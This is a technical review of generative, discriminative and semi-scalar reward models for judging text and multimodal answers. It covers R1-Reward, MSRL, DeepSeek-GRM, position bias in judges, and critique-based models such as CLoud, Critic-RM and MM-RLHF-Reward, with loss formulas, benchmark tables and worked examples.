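In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare two answers at length and then output "1" or "2". The model first learned to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o had written for 200,000 preference pairs, with up to three attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then used only the harder pairs, on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed altogether. The two verdicts were equally common in the data, so favouring one position gave the model no advantage.

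With a standard algorithm called Reinforce++, training collapsed after about 150 steps, and the model wrote garbled text up to the maximum length. Zhang and colleagues identified two numerical causes. One is in the loss for each token, where A is the advantage and ε a small constant, usually between 0.1 and 0.3:

```
ratio = P_new(token) / P_old(token)
loss  = -min( ratio × A,  clip(ratio, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) × A )
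```

The clip is supposed to stop a single update from changing the model too much. It works when A is positive, but when A is negative and the ratio is large, the minimum selects the unclipped term. If a token's log-probability has risen from -10 to -0.1, the ratio is about 20,000, and with A = -1 the loss is also about 20,000. Pre-clip fixes this by limiting the ratio to between 1/1000 and 1000 before this calculation. The loss can still reach 1,000, but a ratio held at the limit no longer depends on the model's weights, so the token contributes no gradient.

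The other cause is the scaling of advantages. If 255 of 256 judgments get a reward of 1 and one gets 0, the error has an advantage of about -16. Zhang and colleagues set an advantage to zero if it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. But if rewards are only 1 or 0 and a share p of judgments are errors, each error has an advantage of -√((1 - p)/p), which is below -3 whenever p is below 10%. The filter then removes every error in the batch, and the model learns only from its correct judgments. Choosing hard pairs probably keeps the error rate above 10% most of the time.

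A further problem was that the reasoning and the verdict could disagree. The model might argue that answer 2 was better and then output "1". If the label was "1", it still earned the full reward, so training reinforced the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues added a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, as a referee that checks whether the two agree:

```
reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format
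```

Each term is 1 or 0. A correct, consistent and well-formatted judgment earns 2, a correct one that contradicts its own reasoning earns 1.5, and a wrong one earns at most 0.5, whether or not it is consistent. The referee doesn't check whether the reasoning is true, so a judgment that misdescribes the photograph but reaches the right verdict can still earn 2.

Zhang and colleagues report that a majority vote over 15 judgments per pair of responses raised R1-Reward's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.9% to 76.5%, although the model's published scores are disputed. They also report that at least one of the 15 judgments was right for almost every pair, and take this as a sign of untapped potential. But 15 random guesses would also include at least one right answer for 99.997% of pairs.

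### MSRL: learning to judge from text first

Reinforcement learning needs labelled pairs, and multimodal ones are scarce. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, do most of the training on text, in three stages:

1. The model imitates 40,000 written judgments of text answers, then goes through reinforcement learning on 400,000 text-only pairs. The vision encoder stays unchanged.
2. Reinforcement learning continues on about 20,000 multimodal pairs in which captions by GPT-5 replace the images and videos. The model earns an extra 0.2 for naming the type of task correctly, and some text-only pairs remain in the mix so that it doesn't forget what it learned from them.
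3. The model goes through reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs with the actual images and videos.

Between the last two stages, a distillation step links captions to images. The caption-trained model writes several judgments for each pair. Wang and colleagues take the majority verdict, discard judgments that disagree with it or have the wrong format, and keep the most confident of the rest. The model then learns to produce both the caption and this judgment from the image alone, so that it describes the image before judging the answers.

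With the eight-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, the method raised macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 66.6% to 75.9%. The baseline is a generative model fine-tuned only to output the verdict on multimodal pairs, so the gain combines the effects of more data, reinforcement learning and written reasoning. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points without the text stage, 1.6 without the captions, 2.5 without the distillation and 3.3 without the final multimodal stage. The method improved accuracy by 18 points on general requests and six on reasoning, but by less than four on hallucination pairs. This is consistent with the method relying mainly on text, since hallucination pairs depend most on checking the image.

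The method also saves less labelled data than the last stage suggests. The caption stage replaces images with captions but still uses the preference labels of multimodal pairs, so the method needs up to 40,000 of these labels. The evidence for mixing in text-only pairs during the caption stage is weak. In a test in the *MSRL* supplement, captions alone scored 74.6%, better than an equal mix (73.8%) and only slightly worse than the best mix (75.5%).

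### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, votes and a second judge

The criteria for a good answer depend on the request, such as tact for a condolence letter or code that runs for a bug fix. DeepSeek-GRM, the text-only judge that Liu and colleagues built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, writes its own principles for each prompt before it writes critiques and scores.

An early experiment showed that the choice of principles matters. On the hard chat section of RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it generated itself, and 77.8% with a set filtered to keep those that had led to correct scores. For the untrained Gemma-2, the corresponding scores were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. The filter used the labels, so the remaining principles may also have hinted at the right answer.

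Liu and colleagues first train the model on judgments it sampled itself, discarding the wrong ones and any prompts on which every sample is right. In some runs they tell the model which answer is best to get usable judgments on hard prompts, but the critiques it then writes sometimes take shortcuts. They then use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the best answer alone gets the highest score and -1 otherwise, including when it ties for first place. They give no reward for correct format, but a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the output readable.

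When the judge is in use, it writes several judgments of the same answers, each time in a new random order and with new principles. Adding up the scores gives each answer its total. A second model, the meta reward model, can first rate the judgments so that only the better half count. This second model is itself discriminative, and learned from examples of right and wrong judgments. Average accuracy over four sets of text comparisons was:

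| Judgments per prompt | Scores added up | Better half only |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most probable text | 69.9 | – |
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM gains 4.9 points over a single random sample when it uses 32 judgments and the meta reward model. A user with time for only one judgment would take the most probable text, and the gain over that is 2.9 points, or 1.1 without the meta reward model. Keeping only the judgment that the meta reward model rated highest gave 71.5%, more than adding up all 32. Much of the improvement therefore comes from recognising good judgments. Principles also contributed, since accuracy with a single judgment fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without them.

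### Position preference

The direction of position bias varies between models. According to *Writing-Zero* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first of two texts about 60% of the time, while a judge fine-tuned for the same task chose the second more often. The bias can be strong enough to decide the verdict. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8% on one instruction-following test and 29.6% when the order of every pair was reversed. The average is 52.7%, barely better than guessing. For generated videos, *AesRM* (2026) found that swapping the order reversed a general-purpose judge's verdict on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another.

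A stricter test counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on RewardBench fell from 78.6% on the usual test to 69.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised both figures by less than two points and left the gap almost unchanged. The paper's own method trains without human labels, using the verdicts the model gives most consistently within and across training rounds. It scored about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on the usual test (80.3% against 80.0%) but better on the strict one (74.2% against 71.4%).

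Warnings in the prompt are common, and the one in *MSRL* tells the judge that both answers are equally likely to be better. A more dependable remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, at twice the cost. Suppose a judge gives answer 1 from the kitchen table example a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Counting verdicts yields one vote each, a tie. Adding the log-odds, log(p/(1 - p)), keeps more of the information:

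```
answer 1 shown first:    log(0.90 / 0.10) =  2.20
answer 1 shown second:   log(0.40 / 0.60) = -0.41
sum                                       =  1.79
```

The sum is positive, so answer 1 wins. Half the sum corresponds to a probability of 0.71. If the judge adds a fixed bonus to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, the bonus favors answer 1 in one order and answer 2 in the other, so it cancels in the sum. A position preference that varies with the content cancels only in part.

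*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on groups of eight generated images, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. When the judge compared each pair in one order only, shuffling the images changed the overall winner in 48.4% of groups. Counting votes from both orders reduced this to 15.6%, and the paper's own method, which adds the log-odds, reduced it to zero. Showing all eight images in one prompt was the least stable approach, with the winner changing in 62.5% of groups. When several images shared a prompt, adding a clearly worse image to three others could also change which of the three won. Across five judges, this happened far more often than random variation would explain.

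Developers can also address position bias during training. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) puts both orders of a pair in the same batch and penalises verdicts that disagree. *GRAM* (2025), a judge trained to predict a label token, also uses a second input with the answers swapped. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) instead filters the data, keeping only pairs on which all the teacher models agree in both orders. In *Writing-Zero*, reinforcement learning moved the judge towards choosing each position equally often on average, but its preference kept swinging between positions from batch to batch until the developers added a correction.

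Pointwise judges avoid this bias, as *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) notes, but the order of other parts of the prompt can still affect their scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges scored answers against a written rubric, reordering parts of the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41% of prompts.

### Unreadable replies, coarse scores and the base model's limits

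Long reasoning can hit the length limit before the verdict appears, or end in the wrong format. Most training recipes therefore reward correct format. Liang and colleagues give a reward of -5 for an invalid output and -1 for a wrong verdict. Reading the probability of a verdict token avoids the problem, because every token has a probability of coming next.

Whole-number scores are often too coarse to separate two good answers, as Chang and colleagues found with image ratings from 1 to 10. Token probabilities are finer, and they improved a prompted judge in Liu and colleagues' tests from 67.6% to 68.1% with eight votes. They probably help less after long reasoning, because once a judge has written "answer 1 is better", the verdict "1" is almost certain to follow, however close the decision was. Averaging several judgments brings back some of the uncertainty, because close cases lead to different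 conclusions on different tries.

Neither voting nor a better format helps if the base model consistently misreads the image. If it wrongly identifies a newspaper on the kitchen table, its reasoning will build on that mistake, and most of its votes will repeat it. Training on verdicts corrects such errors only when they lead to the wrong choice. In one sample judgment from the supplement to *MSRL*, the judge's caption for a photograph of a brick building behind a barrier describes the building as "historic". A few lines later, the judge criticizes answer B for assuming that the building has historic significance, on the grounds that the image does not support this. It still picks answer A, which is the right verdict.

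## Semi-scalar reward models: a critique first, then a number

A semi-scalar reward model writes a critique as a generative model would, then scores the answer as a discriminative model would. Given a prompt x (with its image, if there is one) and an answer y, scoring takes two steps:

```
critique:  c ~ p(c | x, y)     language-modelling head, token by token
score:     r = r(x, y, c)      reward head, once
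```

The symbol ~ means that the model samples the critique c at random, so a second run can produce a different critique and a different score.

The reward head computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the critique, which can draw on the image, the question, the answer and the critique through attention. If the critique of the answer with the invented newspaper includes "there is no newspaper on the table", the head only has to map that statement to a low score. But the head can also draw on the answer directly, so it can give a high score despite a damning critique.

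The Bradley-Terry loss carries over almost unchanged. The models described here judge each answer on its own, so the critique can't point out what another answer does better.

The name "semi-scalar" goes back at least to April 2025, when *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu and colleagues) sorted reward models by their output. Scalar models produce a number, semi-scalar models produce a number and a critique, and generative models produce only a critique, from which a program extracts the score. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang and colleagues) applies the name to multimodal models, with MM-RLHF-Reward as the only example. Usage varies. Pan and colleagues recognise only discriminative and generative models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu and colleagues) places CLoud, an early semi-scalar model, in a subclass of generative models "with scalar outputs",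 which it describes as intermediate between the two main types.

### Critiques from a separate model

The simplest way to give a reward head a critique is to have another model write it. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, prompted a language model to assess each answer separately for truthfulness, helpfulness and how well it followed the instructions. They appended the critique to the answer, with a short template explaining its role, and trained an otherwise ordinary discriminative model on the combined text:

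```
loss = -log sigmoid( r(x, y_chosen, c_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected, c_rejected) - m )
```

The margin m depends on whether annotators graded the chosen answer as slightly better, better or significantly better. With a score gap of 1.2, the loss is 0.26 if m is 0 and 0.60 if m is 1, so training pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong.

The same model wrote the critiques for training and testing, so the reward model learned from critiques of the same quality, including mistakes, as those it would later receive. The critiquing model judged each answer without seeing the other one. Ye and colleagues had only about 5,000 preference pairs, and they estimate that one good critique is worth roughly 40 pairs without critiques. That ratio probably depends on the number of pairs, since critiques helped most when training data were limited.

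Liu and colleagues classify this method as semi-scalar. The two models together fit the definition, but the trained one is a discriminative model with a longer input. Training it can't improve the critiques, and it needs the other model every time it scores an answer.

### CLoud: one model for both steps

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) combines both steps in one model, called CLoud. The training prompts covered chat, instruction following and reasoning. For each prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers, and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct picked the better one. The larger model also wrote a step-by-step critique of what was right and wrong in each answer. These oracle critiques serve as the reference in training, although no person wrote or checked them.

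Training then has three steps:

1. The language model and its language-modelling head learn to imitate the oracle critiques.
2. The resulting model writes its own critiques of all the answers, and these replace the oracle critiques in the training set.
3. Ankner and colleagues add a new reward head and train the whole model on the joint loss:

```
L = L_reward + λ × L_critique

L_reward   = -log sigmoid( r(x, y_chosen, c_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected, c_rejected) )
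L_critique = -(sum of log-probabilities of all tokens in both critiques)
```

The second step matters because the model has no oracle critiques to rely on when it is used. Suppose it overlooks the invented newspaper and writes "accurate and vivid" about the rejected answer. If training includes such critiques, the reward head can learn that the model's praise is sometimes wrong and that it should also attend to the answer itself. Oracle critiques contain almost no misleading praise for it to learn from. When Ankner and colleagues trained the head on oracle critiques for comparison, the model judged answers less accurately at both sizes they tried.

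L_critique preserves the model's ability to write critiques while it learns to score. The weight λ is needed because the two losses differ in scale. A critique of 100 tokens, each predicted with a probability of 0.5, contributes 69 to L_critique, whereas L_reward is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores.

L_critique only makes existing critiques more likely, and L_reward adjusts the model that interprets a critique while keeping the critique's text fixed. Neither loss directly rewards a critique for leading to the right score, whereas reinforcement learning does so for generative judges.

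On RewardBench, CLoud's average accuracy was 4.65 points higher than that of a classic discriminative model when both started from Llama 3 8B, and 5.84 points higher when both started from Llama 3 70B. CLoud did better in all four sections. On chat and safety, the 8B CLoud model beat the 70B classic model.

The gains were smaller when the reward models were used to select answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a benchmark of realistic user requests, and each reward model picked the best. A judge then compared the chosen answers with answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. CLoud's win rate was 1.84 percentage points higher than the classic model's at the smaller size and 0.89 points higher at the larger one. These differences amount to about nine and four prompts out of 500, although Ankner and colleagues averaged over four sets of answers to reduce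 the noise.

The judge in this test was Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which had also labelled the training pairs and written the oracle critiques. Both reward models were trained on its labels, but only CLoud was also trained on its critiques, so some of CLoud's advantage may come from matching this judge more closely. This concern applies less to the RewardBench result because RewardBench's labels come from other sources. Both results date from 2024 and cover only text.

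### Critic-RM: critiques without a teacher

CLoud needs a stronger model to write the oracle critiques, which the developers of the strongest model don't have. Yu, Chen and colleagues therefore built Critic-RM, which learns from its own critiques (*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, 2025). They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a set of preference pairs, some labeled by humans and some made from correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

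Before training, the model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep a pair only if the chosen answer has the higher average score. They then refine the critiques in one of two ways. In the first, the model summarises the critiques of an answer, which should retain points that many of them share and drop isolated errors. In the second, the model rates its own critiques from 1 to 10, and only the two with the highest ratings remain.

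The filter discards some pairs with wrong labels, but it also discards pairs that the model misjudges because they are hard. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model could already rank correctly. R1-Reward does the reverse, reserving reinforcement learning for the pairs on which GPT-4o struggled. The filter also compares only average scores, so a critique with a false statement can survive if the scores are in the right order.

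Joint training faces a conflict. Writing critiques improves with several passes over varied examples, but reward models tend to overfit after more than one. Yu and colleagues solve this with a weight that changes over two passes through the data:

```
L = λ × L_critique + (1 - λ) × L_reward

first pass:   λ = 1
second pass:  λ = 1 - 0.9 × (share of the pass completed)
```

The model trains only on critiques in the first pass. λ falls to 0.55 halfway through the second pass and to 0.1 by the end, so most of the weight is then on the scores.

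They justify the two-part loss by treating the critique as a hidden variable. The probability that the chosen answer wins is an average over all the critiques that might come before the scores:

```
P(chosen wins | x) = average over critiques of P(chosen wins | x, critiques)
```

Training on individual critiques minimises an upper bound on the loss of the averaged probability, because the negative logarithm of an average is never larger than the average of the negative logarithms (Jensen's inequality). For example, if one pair of critiques leads to a probability of 0.9 and another to 0.5, the averaged probability is 0.7, with a loss of 0.36, while the average of the two separate losses is 0.40. The derivation assumes that the critiques come from an ideal source, and the filtered critiques stand in for these.

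On RewardBench, the two versions of Critic-RM scored 3.2 and 4.1 points higher than a discriminative model trained on the same pairs, while CLoud scored only about one point higher than that model.

### MM-RLHF-Reward: critiques from people

MM-RLHF-Reward, from February 2025, is the main semi-scalar model for images and video. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a discriminative model does not use the written explanations that annotators can provide, while a generative judge depends on how well the model follows instructions and often gives scores that vary widely between runs.

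The model was trained on the 120,000 ranked pairs in the *MM-RLHF* dataset. About 24,000 of the prompts concern images, 4,000 video and 2,000 safety. Models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the answers. Annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image or video, and ethics, then ranked the answers and gave reasons for the scores and the ranking.

The annotators' reasons were accurate but short, and training on them directly brought little improvement. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand them, with strict instructions not to speculate. For example, an annotator's note on the photo of the kitchen table might read "oranges and mug right, newspaper made up". GPT-4o might expand this to "The answer correctly identifies the bowl of oranges and the blue mug. However, it also describes a folded newspaper, which does not appear in the photograph."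 The judgment is still the annotator's, but GPT-4o supplies the wording, and any detail it adds is not a human observation.

The model learns to write and to score at the same time:

```
L = L_critique + L_score

L_critique = -(sum over tokens of log p(next token of c | x, y, earlier tokens of c))
L_score    = -log sigmoid( r(x, y_chosen, c_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected, c_rejected) )
```

The formula resembles CLoud's with λ set to 1, but the critiques in L_score are different. MM-RLHF-Reward trains its reward head on the expanded human critiques and never on its own. Zhang and colleagues call this teacher forcing, and their reason is that the model's own critiques are too noisy early in training. In use, the model has only its own critiques. The main semi-scalar methods differ on exactly this point:

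| Method | Source of critiques for training the writer | Critiques for training the reward head | Critiques in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | no training of the writer | from a separate model | from the same separate model |
| CLoud | Llama-3.1-405B | its own | its own |
| Critic-RM | its own, filtered and refined | its own, filtered and refined | its own, as written |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | people, expanded by GPT-4o | people, expanded by GPT-4o | its own |

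The mismatch is largest for MM-RLHF-Reward. An annotator who has just ranked the answers writes reasons that largely reveal the ranking. The head can achieve a low loss by learning that "does not appear in the photograph" goes with a low score, without using the photograph itself. If the model then misses the newspaper and writes a favourable critique, the head has had little training on how to score an answer correctly when the critique is wrong. Critic-RM has a milder version of the problem, because its filter relies on labels that aren't available when the model is used.

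Zhang and colleagues used the finished model to adjust how strongly another model learns from each preference pair. They trained that model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from the pairs themselves instead of from new answers. DPO has a strength parameter β, which they set separately for each pair:

```
β = β0 × (1 + w × (1 - exp(-k × gap)))
```

Here, gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, β0 is the starting value of 0.1, and w and k are constants. A gap of zero leaves β at β0, and a large gap raises it towards (1 + w)β0, so pairs with a clear winner count for more. A verdict of "1" alone doesn't provide a gap, although the probability of a verdict token could.

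### Averaging over several critiques

Since the critique is random, a semi-scalar model can write several and average the scores:

```
r = ( r(x, y, c_1) + r(x, y, c_2) + ... + r(x, y, c_m) ) / m
```

The benefit has been small in tests on text. Ankner and colleagues report gains of up to 0.70 points on reasoning tasks for the smaller CLoud model and 0.49 for the larger. Using 32 critiques per answer raised Critic-RM's average accuracy on RewardBench from 89.6% to 90.5% in the version that summarises critiques and from 90.5% to 91.0% in the other version.

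Liu and colleagues built a version of CLoud on Gemma-2-27B, the base model of DeepSeek-GRM. Averaging its scores over eight critiques instead of using one raised its mean accuracy from 68.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 0.3 points compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. They attribute the difference to the reward head, whose scores barely changed even when the critiques changed a lot. The head may have relied mainly on the answer, or the critiques may have differed in wording but agreed on how good the answer was.

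### Borderline cases

Some judges write a critique and a number but have no reward head. A judge that ends with "7 out of 10" is generative, because it produces the 7 as a token. The judge in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) is also generative, although its output looks semi-scalar. It writes its reasoning, a critique and then a score between 0 and 1. Its developers had to refine the scores with reinforcement learning, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss can adjust a reward head's output directly. Critic-RM uses both generated scores and a reward head. The generated scores, from 1 to 10, serve only to filter the training data, and the reward head computes the final score.

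*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a judge that is trained on human critiques but is generative, because it writes a critique and then chooses A or B. Learning from human critiques therefore doesn't by itself make a model semi-scalar.

Judges that write out their reasoning and then take their score from the probability of "Yes" are harder to classify. The mathematics checker in *Generative Verifiers* can work this way. Liu and colleagues' *Inference-Time Scaling* counts such judges as semi-scalar. If the definition of semi-scalar requires a reward head, they are generative instead, but the difference is slight, since scoring by two verdict tokens amounts to a linear reward head. The label has little practical importance here because a misleading critique can distort the score in both designs.

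Conversely, a model can learn from critiques but write none in use. Math-minos, which Liu and colleagues mention in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, trains on written feedback, then scores the steps of a mathematical solution with numbers alone. It is discriminative because the definition concerns what a model does when it judges. The feedback may have improved its internal states, but users see only the scores.

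*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses a generative judge that writes out its reasoning and a small separate model that scores the quality of each chain of reasoning. The small model resembles DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model. It scores the reasoning, whereas a semi-scalar model scores the answer.

Z-Reward turns written reasoning into a model that judges without writing. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, built it for images generated from a text prompt, which it rates for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well they match the prompt. Human annotators scored each of these on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A large teacher model writes its reasoning and then assigns a probability q(s) to each possible score s. The final score is the expected value:

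```
score = sum over s of  s × q(s | prompt, image, criterion, reasoning)
```

If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, the expected score is 4.2. A judge that output only the most likely score would give this image a 4, and might also give a 4 to an image with an expected score of 3.8.

The teacher learns through GRPO and gets higher rewards when its scores, and the gaps between its scores for two images, are close to the human ones. Two other losses adjust the score probabilities and the gaps directly. Jin and colleagues avoid the Bradley-Terry loss because it keeps pushing the two scores apart even after the gap matches the human one.

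A smaller student model then learns to predict the teacher's probabilities from the prompt and the image alone, without the reasoning:

```
loss = KL( q_teacher(s | prompt, image, criterion, reasoning)  ||  q_student(s | prompt, image, criterion) )
```

The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. If the teacher favours a 4 after one line of reasoning and a 3 after another, the student minimises its average loss by predicting the average of the two distributions. A single pass through the student can therefore approximate the average of many written judgments from the teacher. On Jin and colleagues' own test set, the student agreed with human preferences on 88.6% of pairs and the teacher on 89.6%.

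Jin and colleagues classify both the teacher and the student as generative, and neither has a reward head. The teacher would be semi-scalar under Liu and colleagues' wider definition, because it writes its reasoning and then takes its score from token probabilities. The student writes no critique, so it isn't semi-scalar under either definition. When scoring, it most resembles a discriminative model, except that it outputs a distribution over scores.

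Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the direct losses can make the teacher's score depend less on its reasoning, though they believe this happens in only a minority of cases. The same can happen in semi-scalar models, because a reward head with access to the answer can learn to score it without using the critique.

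## How critique quality limits the score

A semi-scalar reward model can fail in a way that a discriminative one can't: it can write a false critique and then score the answer accordingly. The argument that this limits its accuracy has two premises:

1. The reward head computes the score partly from the critique.
2. A false critique is misleading evidence about the answer.

If both are true, the model ranks fewer pairs correctly as its critiques get worse. But each is only partly true. A head that ignored critiques and scored the answer directly would not be harmed by bad critiques or helped by good ones. A false critique can also be harmless. In the kitchen table example, the model might miss the invented newspaper and generate a false criticism that the table is not sunlit, which would still lower the score of the worse answer.

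### A break-even point

A simple model shows how good the critiques must be before they are worth writing:

```
accuracy = q × a_good + (1 - q) × a_bad
```

Here, q is the share of pairs with sound critiques, a_good is the accuracy on those pairs, and a_bad is the accuracy on the rest. A discriminative model with accuracy a_plain does equally well when:

```
q = (a_plain - a_bad) / (a_good - a_bad)
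```

Two of the values can come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of MM-RLHF-Reward, where accuracy was 0.93 with human critiques and 0.75 for a version without critiques. The value of a_bad is an assumption. If it is 0.40, so that a bad critique leads the head to the wrong choice more often than not, the break-even point is 0.35/0.53, or about 0.66. Critiques then improve accuracy only if they are sound for more than about two thirds of pairs.

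These values are illustrative. Raising a_bad to 0.50 lowers the break-even point to 0.58, and raising it to 0.60 lowers it to 0.45. A better discriminative model raises the break-even point. If a_plain were 0.85 and a_bad 0.40, critiques would have to be sound for 85% of pairs. Each pair has two critiques, so if both must be sound and errors are independent, a q of 0.66 means that 81% of individual critiques are sound.

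The model also treats every critique as either sound or bad and every pair as equally hard. In practice, bad critiques are probably most common on hard pairs, where a discriminative model would also do worse than its average.

### MM-RLHF-Reward with human critiques

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of their reward model, all built on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. One learned only to score. Another also learned to write the annotators' short reasons. The finished model learned from the reasons that GPT-4o had expanded. In a further test, they gave the finished model human critiques of the test answers instead of letting it write its own. The results, as Acc / Acc+ in per cent, were:

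| Category | No critiques | Short human reasons | Expanded reasons | Human critiques supplied in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 90 / 80 | 83 / 70 | 93 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Long answers | 70 / 40 | 92 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Short answers | 79 / 60 | 68 / 40 | 71 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| Safety | 69 / 33 | 69 / 17 | 66 / 17 | 69 / 17 |
| Video | 70 / 60 | 80 / 60 | 92 / 80 | 92 / 90 |
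| Overall | 75 / 50 | 79 / 57 | 85 / 67 | 93 / 87 |

Overall accuracy rises with each step, but the finished model's advantage over the version without critiques comes from long answers and video. Writing the checks down may help with long answers because they contain many statements to check.

On short answers, the version without critiques gets 79% of pairs right, compared with 71% for the finished model. When the finished model receives human critiques instead of its own, it gets all of these pairs right. Its head can evidently score short answers, and its own critiques lower its accuracy. This is the clearest sign in the table that critique quality limits the score.

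On safety prompts, however, human critiques don't help. With them, the model ranks all the answers correctly for only one safety prompt in six, the same as with its own critiques. The version without critiques does so for two in six, so poor critiques can't be the main problem here. Safety prompts are a small part of the training data, so the head may not have learned what matters in safety critiques. Or the annotators may have ranked some answers by differences that they left out of their written reasons. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the result.

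The test set is too small to support fine distinctions. With 46 prompts, an Acc+ of 67% has a sampling error of about 14 points either way. The category scores imply that the finished model got at least eight prompts right that the version without critiques got wrong, and got at least three wrong that the other version got right. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a fifth of the time. Supplying human critiques had a much clearer effect, with a net gain of nine prompts and no drop in Acc+ in any category.

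One of the published figures also looks wrong. The category scores for the version without critiques correspond to 26 of 46 prompts, an Acc+ of 57%, not the reported 50%. In the other columns, the category scores and the overall Acc+ agree. If 57% is correct, the short human reasons did not raise Acc+, and the expanded reasons raised it by 11 points instead of the reported 17. The overall Acc reported for the version without critiques may also be slightly too low. Category sizes that fit the other columns suggest about 77%, which would raise the break-even point from 0.66 to 0.70.

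### Whether human critiques give away the answer

The 93% may overstate what good critiques can do. The annotators who wrote the critiques also chose the test labels, so a critique also reveals its writer's preference. If an annotator found a description "a little dull", the head can predict a lower rank even if most people would have liked it.

The problem would probably be worse if the critiques stated the ranking outright. Zhang and colleagues built them from the annotators' reasons for the scores, not from their separate justifications of the overall ranking. But the scores and the ranking are likely to agree closely. A fairer test would use critiques by a second annotator who had not seen the first one's ranking. Another test would give the head only the critiques, without the image or the answers. If it still ranked nearly all pairs correctly, the original test would mostly measure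 how well the head recovers an annotator's opinion from the critiques. Zhang and colleagues report neither test.

Human critiques also resemble the head's training data more closely than the model's own critiques do. The increase from 85% to 93% therefore reflects more accurate content, knowledge of the annotator's preference, and closer resemblance to the training data.

### When the head has never seen the model's own critiques

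Experiments on CLoud come closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. Ankner and colleagues compared the normal version, whose head learns from self-generated critiques, with one trained on oracle critiques throughout. Both wrote their own critiques in the test. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16 win rate, 8B | Best-of-16 win rate, 70B |
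|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal CLoud minus discriminative model | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Oracle-trained version minus normal CLoud | -5.60 | -3.03 | -3.31 | -1.56 |
| Oracle-trained version minus discriminative model (sum) | -0.95 | +2.81 | -1.47 | -0.67 |

Training on oracle critiques lowers the scores, even though those critiques are better (last row). The smaller model loses its entire advantage on RewardBench, and both sizes select worse answers than a discriminative model. Among the separate sections of RewardBench, the only exception is hard chat at the larger size, where the oracle-trained version does not do significantly worse.

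In the break-even model, training on self-generated critiques probably raises a_bad, because the head learns not to rely on them completely. If a_bad rose from 0.40 to 0.60, the share of sound critiques needed to break even would fall from 66% to 45%, even if the critiques were no better.

The experiment doesn't isolate the head perfectly. The oracle-trained version also kept learning to write critiques from oracle examples, while the normal version was trained on its own critiques, so the two may have written somewhat different critiques in the test.

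MM-RLHF-Reward trains its head on critiques it didn't write but scores answers using its own, a mismatch that hurt CLoud. This could explain part of the gap between its results with its own critiques and with human ones, as well as its weakness on short answers. BaseReward rebuilt the design with critiques by GPT-4o and also got weaker results. Repeating CLoud's second step with MM-RLHF-Reward would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment. The finished model would write critiques of all the training answers, and its head would then learn from them. Zhang and colleagues avoided self-generated critiques because of noise early in training, which should matter less once the model is finished.

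### Averaging over several critiques

Averaging the scores from several critiques is the simplest attempt at a repair, because it requires no new training. How much it can help depends on whether the errors differ from one critique to the next:

```
error with critique i                  = shared error + individual error_i
error variance, average of m critiques = V_shared + V_individual / m
```

If the two variances are both 1, a single critique has an error variance of 2, and averaging 16 critiques reduces it to 1.06. Averaging more critiques can't bring it below 1. If the model overlooks the newspaper on every try, the error is entirely shared and averaging doesn't help.

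Ankner and colleagues sampled up to 16 critiques per answer. Accuracy improved only on the reasoning section of RewardBench, by less than a point, and the win rate in best-of-N did not improve. They then sorted the reasoning problems by the number of sentences in the answers, as a rough measure of the number of steps. Accuracy improved consistently for answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, it declined once the model used more than eight critiques, possibly because a long solution gives the model more chances to make the same mistake in every critique.

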